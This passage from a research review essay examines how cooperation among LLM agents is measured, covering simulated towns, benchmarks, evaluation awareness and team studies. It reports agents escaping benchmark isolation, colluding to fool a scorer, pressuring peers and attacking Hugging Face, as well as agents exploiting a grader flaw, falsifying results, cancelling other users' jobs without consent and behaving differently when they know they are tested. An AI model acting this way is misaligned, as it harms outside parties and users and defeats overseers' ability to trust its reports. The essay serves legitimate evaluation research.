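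### What each design can explain

Hansen and colleagues kept the models and jobs the same and changed only the goal, so they can attribute the donations to the goal. Their evidence about model size is weaker because each model appears only once in the group and the models come from different families. The closest comparison is between two Qwen3.5 models. With equal token prices and the individual goal, the larger model used 153 units a round and the smaller used 71, so the larger generated about twice as much text. The margins of error are also wide because each condition had only five runs. In the standard version with the individual goal, one of the larger models averaged 14 active rounds, with a standard deviation of 9.5.

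Emergence World can show behaviour that 30 rounds of exam questions can't, such as agents writing laws or taking revenge for a fire several days earlier. But the published comparison changes only the model, so it can't show which feature of the town led to an outcome. Removing the theft tool, for example, would show whether stolen credits contributed to the deaths in the Grok town.

Long simulations are expensive to repeat, but Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had already diverged within the first week. Two one-week runs would take about as long as one 15-day run and would give a first indication of how much the outcome varies by chance.

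## What simulated cooperation shows about agents in real use

Repeating a simulated town would show how much its outcome varies by chance. But even a result that recurs in every run may not hold outside the simulation, a problem that researchers call a lack of external validity. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the field's standard games have this problem. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, it argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings, for five reasons:

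- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Agents react to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives.
- Well-known games probably appear in the training data, which may shape how models play them.
- Models pursue goals weakly, so apparent cooperation may only mean that an agent failed to work out how to gain by defecting.
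- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

The latest work the Foundation cites is from September 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, and newer evidence strengthens some of these objections and weakens others.

### Simple games and complex ones

Benchmarks have become more complex. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues also reward joint work separately from general progress, which reduces, but does not remove, the risk of confusing cooperation with skill.

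Even a complex test may not predict how models behave in other settings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated others in each of six environments, using 13,590 scenarios. The correlation between the rankings averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relation. With only six models, the correlation for any one pair of environments is very uncertain, but the average covers 15 pairs, and a strong general tendency to manipulate should have raised it well above zero. If cooperation varies as much between tasks, a model that ranks first for cooperation in a fishery simulation could rank anywhere in a negotiation.

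### Wording and familiar games

The objection about wording has grown stronger. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation largely disappeared. Conversely, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that putting a plain game into a moral context raised every model's cooperation rate and lowered its payoff.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a model's briefing can matter just as much. The benchmark measures harm to bystanders, not cooperation between agents. A model drives two tractors that bring in corn for the same farm. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually takes 2 units of fuel. It always has fuel to spare. One briefing says that the team's score depends on deliveries, teamwork and morality, and another leaves out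 morality. With morality included, five of six reasoning models drove over the animal in less than 6% of encounters, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 39%. Without it, all six did so in at least 84%.

The standard briefing also has four bullet points about how the tractor works, which never mention animals. Removing them cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. An unrelated passage of the same length had no such effect, so prompt length isn't the cause. Brazilek and colleagues think operating instructions make a model answer as a driver following the rules of a machine. Agents in real use usually have long operating instructions, so testing them on a social dilemma with a short, clean prompt may make them look better behaved than they will be.

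The morality briefing also had no significant effect on how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field. The simulator stopped the tractor at every animal and spelled out the options, but listed the neighbour's corn among the possible destinations without comment. In most social dilemmas, as in the encounters with animals, the prompt sets out the choice and its consequences. In ordinary work, an agent often has to notice for itself that an action affects someone else.

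Newer benchmarks reduce the problem of familiar games by varying the game, so a model can't simply recall a solution. Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup has millions of possible rule sets, and each episode of ALEM changes which tasks require joint work. A model could still have learned a general attitude, such as the textbook view that rational players defect. This threatens external validity less, because the same attitude might also influence the model in real use.

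### Stronger pursuit of goals

The objection about weak goals is now largely out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked for days toward a common aim and divided the work among hundreds of participants. Incompetence is a less likely explanation for cooperation between agents this capable than it was for GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated in CoopEval because it didn't follow its own reasoning.

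But even current agents don't pursue goals reliably in every setting. In a 2026 simulation of a shared computing budget, described below, most agents in large teams never did anything. Many cooperation benchmarks also use small or older models, to which the Foundation's objection may still apply.

### Telling models that they are being evaluated

Brazilek and colleagues tested evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by changing the briefing. One new version told the model that this was an evaluation and that its actions were being recorded. Another added the treatment of animals to the list of things that counted toward the score. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal, based on 30 shifts per briefing:

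| Briefing | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Says that it is an evaluation | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| Says that animals count | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Mentioning the evaluation roughly halved Sonnet's rate (p = 0.009), while Haiku's rate fell slightly, which could be due to chance (p = 0.34). Sonnet's fall was smaller than the one from removing four bullet points about the tractor.

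The experiment can't fully isolate evaluation awareness. The new briefing also mentioned recording, which may itself have improved the models' behavior, as being watched does with people. The standard briefing already mentioned a team score, so the models may have suspected a test from the start, which would make the measured effect too small. Many described the task as a game or simulation in their reasoning, but this didn't predict whether they spared the animals.

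*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7, meaning it ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This result shows that models could adapt to tests, but it doesn't show that they do, because a probe can detect a difference that has no effect on a model's behavior.

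Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The OpenAI agents knew that an automated scorer would judge them, and many spent their time trying to fool it. The effect of evaluation awareness probably depends on what an agent thinks the evaluator wants. Scores will be too high if agents in a simulated fishery guess that the researchers hope for restraint, and may be too low if agents in a matrix game think they are solving a game theory exercise. Researchers could test this by adding briefings like those in the table to a fishery simulation, but about cooperation instead of animals.

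### Measuring properties of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the separate capabilities and propensities that lead agents to cooperate. A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is its tendency to do it. An agent may be able to deceive, for example, but rarely do so. The Foundation lists 27 properties in five groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Does the agent help others at a material cost to itself? |
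| Modelling itself and others | Can it judge how trustworthy others are? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep a commitment that has become costly? |
| Norms | Does it support existing norms by sanctioning those who break them? |
| Strategy | Does it look for changes that benefit someone and harm nobody? |

The proposal requires research on how a property of agents affects the outcome when they interact, and separate research on how strongly a particular agent has that property. In a fishery, for example, an agent's restraint in fishing may depend on whether it can forecast the stock, gives weight to later income and expects others to limit their catch. Researchers could measure each property with many short tasks in different wordings, so the result would depend less on one scenario. The Foundation adds that such tasks may be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

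Simulations would still be useful in this approach for testing causal hypotheses. If researchers expect agents with all three properties to sustain the lake and agents without the first to fail, they can test both kinds in a simulated fishery. Such an experiment can prove the explanation wrong, which a ranking of models by survival time can't do. Writing on the Foundation's site, Tewolde similarly describes CoopEval's results as "not final verdicts" but a starting point for tests in richer environments.

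The main difficulty is that an agent's properties may not be stable across tasks or groups. Deception and persuasion are both on the Foundation's list, but the results of Zaman and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to manipulate depends heavily on the task. The Foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. It also asks whether leaving out an important property would make earlier analysis obsolete.

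### Software teams in which nobody checks the result

Several 2026 studies come closer to the work companies give agents, although most are still simulations. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write real software for simulated clients. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic, and no hospital used the program.

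The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 · $4,000 + 73 · $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The cost limit allowed only 14 treatments, enough for half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents' choices with those of teams. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program, and the programmers couldn't message one another. Each combination of model and design had about 30 runs.

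With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its gap on one task would have predicted its gap on the other.

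The recommender's targets were harder to meet than the study suggests. Half of the 90 test articles were misinformation and the program had to recommend 50, so even a perfect program would have to include at least five false articles, or 10%. The target was at most 5%. The target for views was also impossible to meet. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between single agents and teams, since both had the same targets, but it makes the task less like ordinary work.

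The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 0.039, so they statistically explained 84% of it. The evidence was much weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

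Even for sepsis, 84% may be too high. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed. It had instructions not to let this number influence its labels, but if the number did influence them, the labels would seem to explain more than they do.

The interventions are better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Having the manager write down the safety requirements and making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, worked most reliably. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead, also worked best for simulated consultants running on Opus 4.1.

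The researchers proposed a cause, changed it and checked the outcome, which is close to how the Foundation recommends using simulation. Their result also shows a limit of testing agents one at a time, since a model that checks its work when alone may stop checking when it works with other agents.

### Agents that work for different people

In *Aligning AI Teams*, all the agents had the same employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared a team in which every user has an agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The table shows results for teams whose agents could message one another:

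| Setting | Shared resource | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | testing machines | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | full calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, with anyone they displaced rebooked. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

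The gap had different causes in different settings. In the research jobs, fewer agents took part as the team grew. Among Sonnet 5's agents, 66% did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, agents often failed to use information they had. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Many of its agents had booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

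The personal assistants often failed because of how the scaffold delivered messages. The user's request reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but it had entered that agent's prompt by the time of the order in only 47% to 67%. To test this explanation, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Readers of a benchmark that reported only the final orders might have concluded that the models ignored other people's wishes.

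In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the score of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. The coordinator scored 84%, so a few sentences can change a score by more than the difference between a coordinator and a team. The result doesn't show that teams are better, because the coordinator didn't have the new instructions.

Unlike the agents in a team, a coordinator has no rival agents to deal with and sees every request in one prompt. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of competing interests with the effect of divided information. Testing a team whose agents have separate information but all work for one user would help to distinguish these effects.

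Anthropic describes a similar weakness. Its agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs, but they have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals when no clear hierarchy exists.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

The case with the most direct consequences outside a simulation began as a benchmark on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the test.

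Many of these agents had tasks that an error in the benchmark had made impossible. They organised large projects to find a general way to fool the scorer. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily.

The agents often sacrificed less than their apparent altruism suggests. When an experiment ends an agent's run, the agent gives up whatever chance it thought it had of passing its task. Some agents thought this chance was close to zero, either because their task was impossible or because they believed the scorer would disqualify them. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score to lose. Agents in this position gave up much less than a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, who could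 always have earned a point by defecting.

In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three reasons for the sacrifices: training that makes models agreeable, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and training that rewards a group of agents for a shared result. Experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. If agreeableness is the cause, agents should sacrifice themselves more often under pressure, even for a pointless experiment. If group rewards are the cause, models trained without them should sacrifice themselves less often.

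The case can't show how often agents in general would behave like this. The agents on the message board were a small, self-selected share of those OpenAI launched, and many found it while looking for a way to cheat. METR had six working days at OpenAI, couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. But the case does show that agents can cooperate on a large scale, at some disadvantage to themselves, without being asked to.

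### A hundred research agents

Google DeepMind saw both cheating and resistance to it in an experiment with 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Clark's summary of the company's paper in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The agents were given 71 mathematical problems to solve and told not to cheat. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that automatically shared every accepted solution. The setting was artificial, but the mathematics was real and included unsolved problems.

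After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and a way to exploit it spread through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to pass the other 34. The final score was 71 out of 71, but only 52% of the solutions were genuine.

Sixty-two of the agents never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that did, nine used it readily, five hesitated before using it, and 24, nearly two-thirds, refused to cheat and protested. Their protests had no effect because they couldn't remove a false solution or penalise anyone, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. Police reports in Emergence World were equally ineffective.

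The agents that changed their minds faced something like a social dilemma. Solved problems left the pool, so honest agents kept losing them to cheats who had done far less work. Some also thought the ban was a bluff, because false solutions kept passing the grader. The group would have scored very highly on a measure of knowledge sharing, since the trick spread through the library as efficiently as genuine proofs did.

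Most of the informed agents in this experiment refused to cheat, but over 90% of the agents already established on OpenAI's message board when the attack began joined it. The two cases differ in their models, instructions and tasks, so we can't tell which of these explains the different outcomes. DeepMind's result also comes from a single run, in which one early discovery influenced everything that followed.

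### When more cooperation is worse

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) proposes a measure that discounts cooperation won by manipulation. In its simulations, a language model tries to make a network of agents more cooperative. The Ethical Cooperation Score multiplies the cooperation rate by three values between 0 and 1, for the agents' autonomy, the integrity of what they know or believe, and fairness between subgroups:

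score = cooperation · autonomy · integrity · fairness.

Without restrictions, the cooperation rate was 0.873, but autonomy fell to 0.867 and the final score was 0.645. When a set of rules filtered out manipulative strategies, cooperation fell to 0.770, but the score rose to

0.770 · 0.985 · 0.995 · 0.982 ≈ 0.741.

Ranking the two systems by cooperation alone would put the manipulative one first. But the new ranking depends on a value judgment, because multiplying the scores makes a 10% loss of autonomy count as much as a 10% loss of cooperation. The manipulative system would come first again if the three penalties counted for less than about half as much (each raised to a power below 0.47).

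Like group welfare in the simulated market, the score leaves out anyone who isn't one of the agents. It would penalise the pressure from recruiters on OpenAI's message board but not the harm to Hugging Face.

Uncooperative acts can also improve a group's result. In Paliskara and colleagues' simulation of a shared computing budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than episodes of the same scenario without it. The group score therefore doesn't show this interference, which the affected users would certainly notice. For agents in real use, a cooperation score needs to be reported with at least two other measures, one of how the agents treated one another's users and one of what happened to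 people outside the group.

### A prediction that real use could prove wrong

Realistic tasks make it more plausible that a result will carry over to real use, but they don't show that it will. Better evidence would come from predicting how agents will behave before deployment, then checking the prediction against records of what they did. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues report such a check.

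The rule about unread messages would be a good candidate. Suppose a company's assistants place group orders and currently ignore a user's request in 30% of them. Researchers might use the simulation to predict that the rule will lower this to 20%. They would publish the prediction in advance, along with what counts as an ignored request, how long the trial will last and what result would count against the prediction. The company would then introduce the rule for a random half of its customer groups. People who didn't know which half an order came from would judge whether it honoured the request.

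With 400 independent orders in each half, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.3 · 0.7/400 + 0.2 · 0.8/400) ≈ 0.03.

A true fall of 10 percentage points would therefore be easy to distinguish from chance. Orders from the same group of customers aren't independent, so the trial would need more orders than this.

Researchers could test a ranking of models in a similar way, by using it to predict which models will cause the fewest conflicts between users. The benchmark's predictions should also be more accurate than a simpler forecast, such as one based on how well each model does the same work alone. If they aren't, the cooperation score may just be a laborious way to measure general ability.

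The records have to come from a system that the agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly in small tests. For group orders, the restaurant's own records would be safer to rely on than the assistants' accounts of what they did.

The company would also have to count how often the agents had a conflict to resolve. If only 20 of 1,000 orders involve competing requests and the agents mishandle all 20, 98% of orders still go smoothly. The company should compare the benchmark result with the share of conflicts the agents handled well, which is zero in this example.
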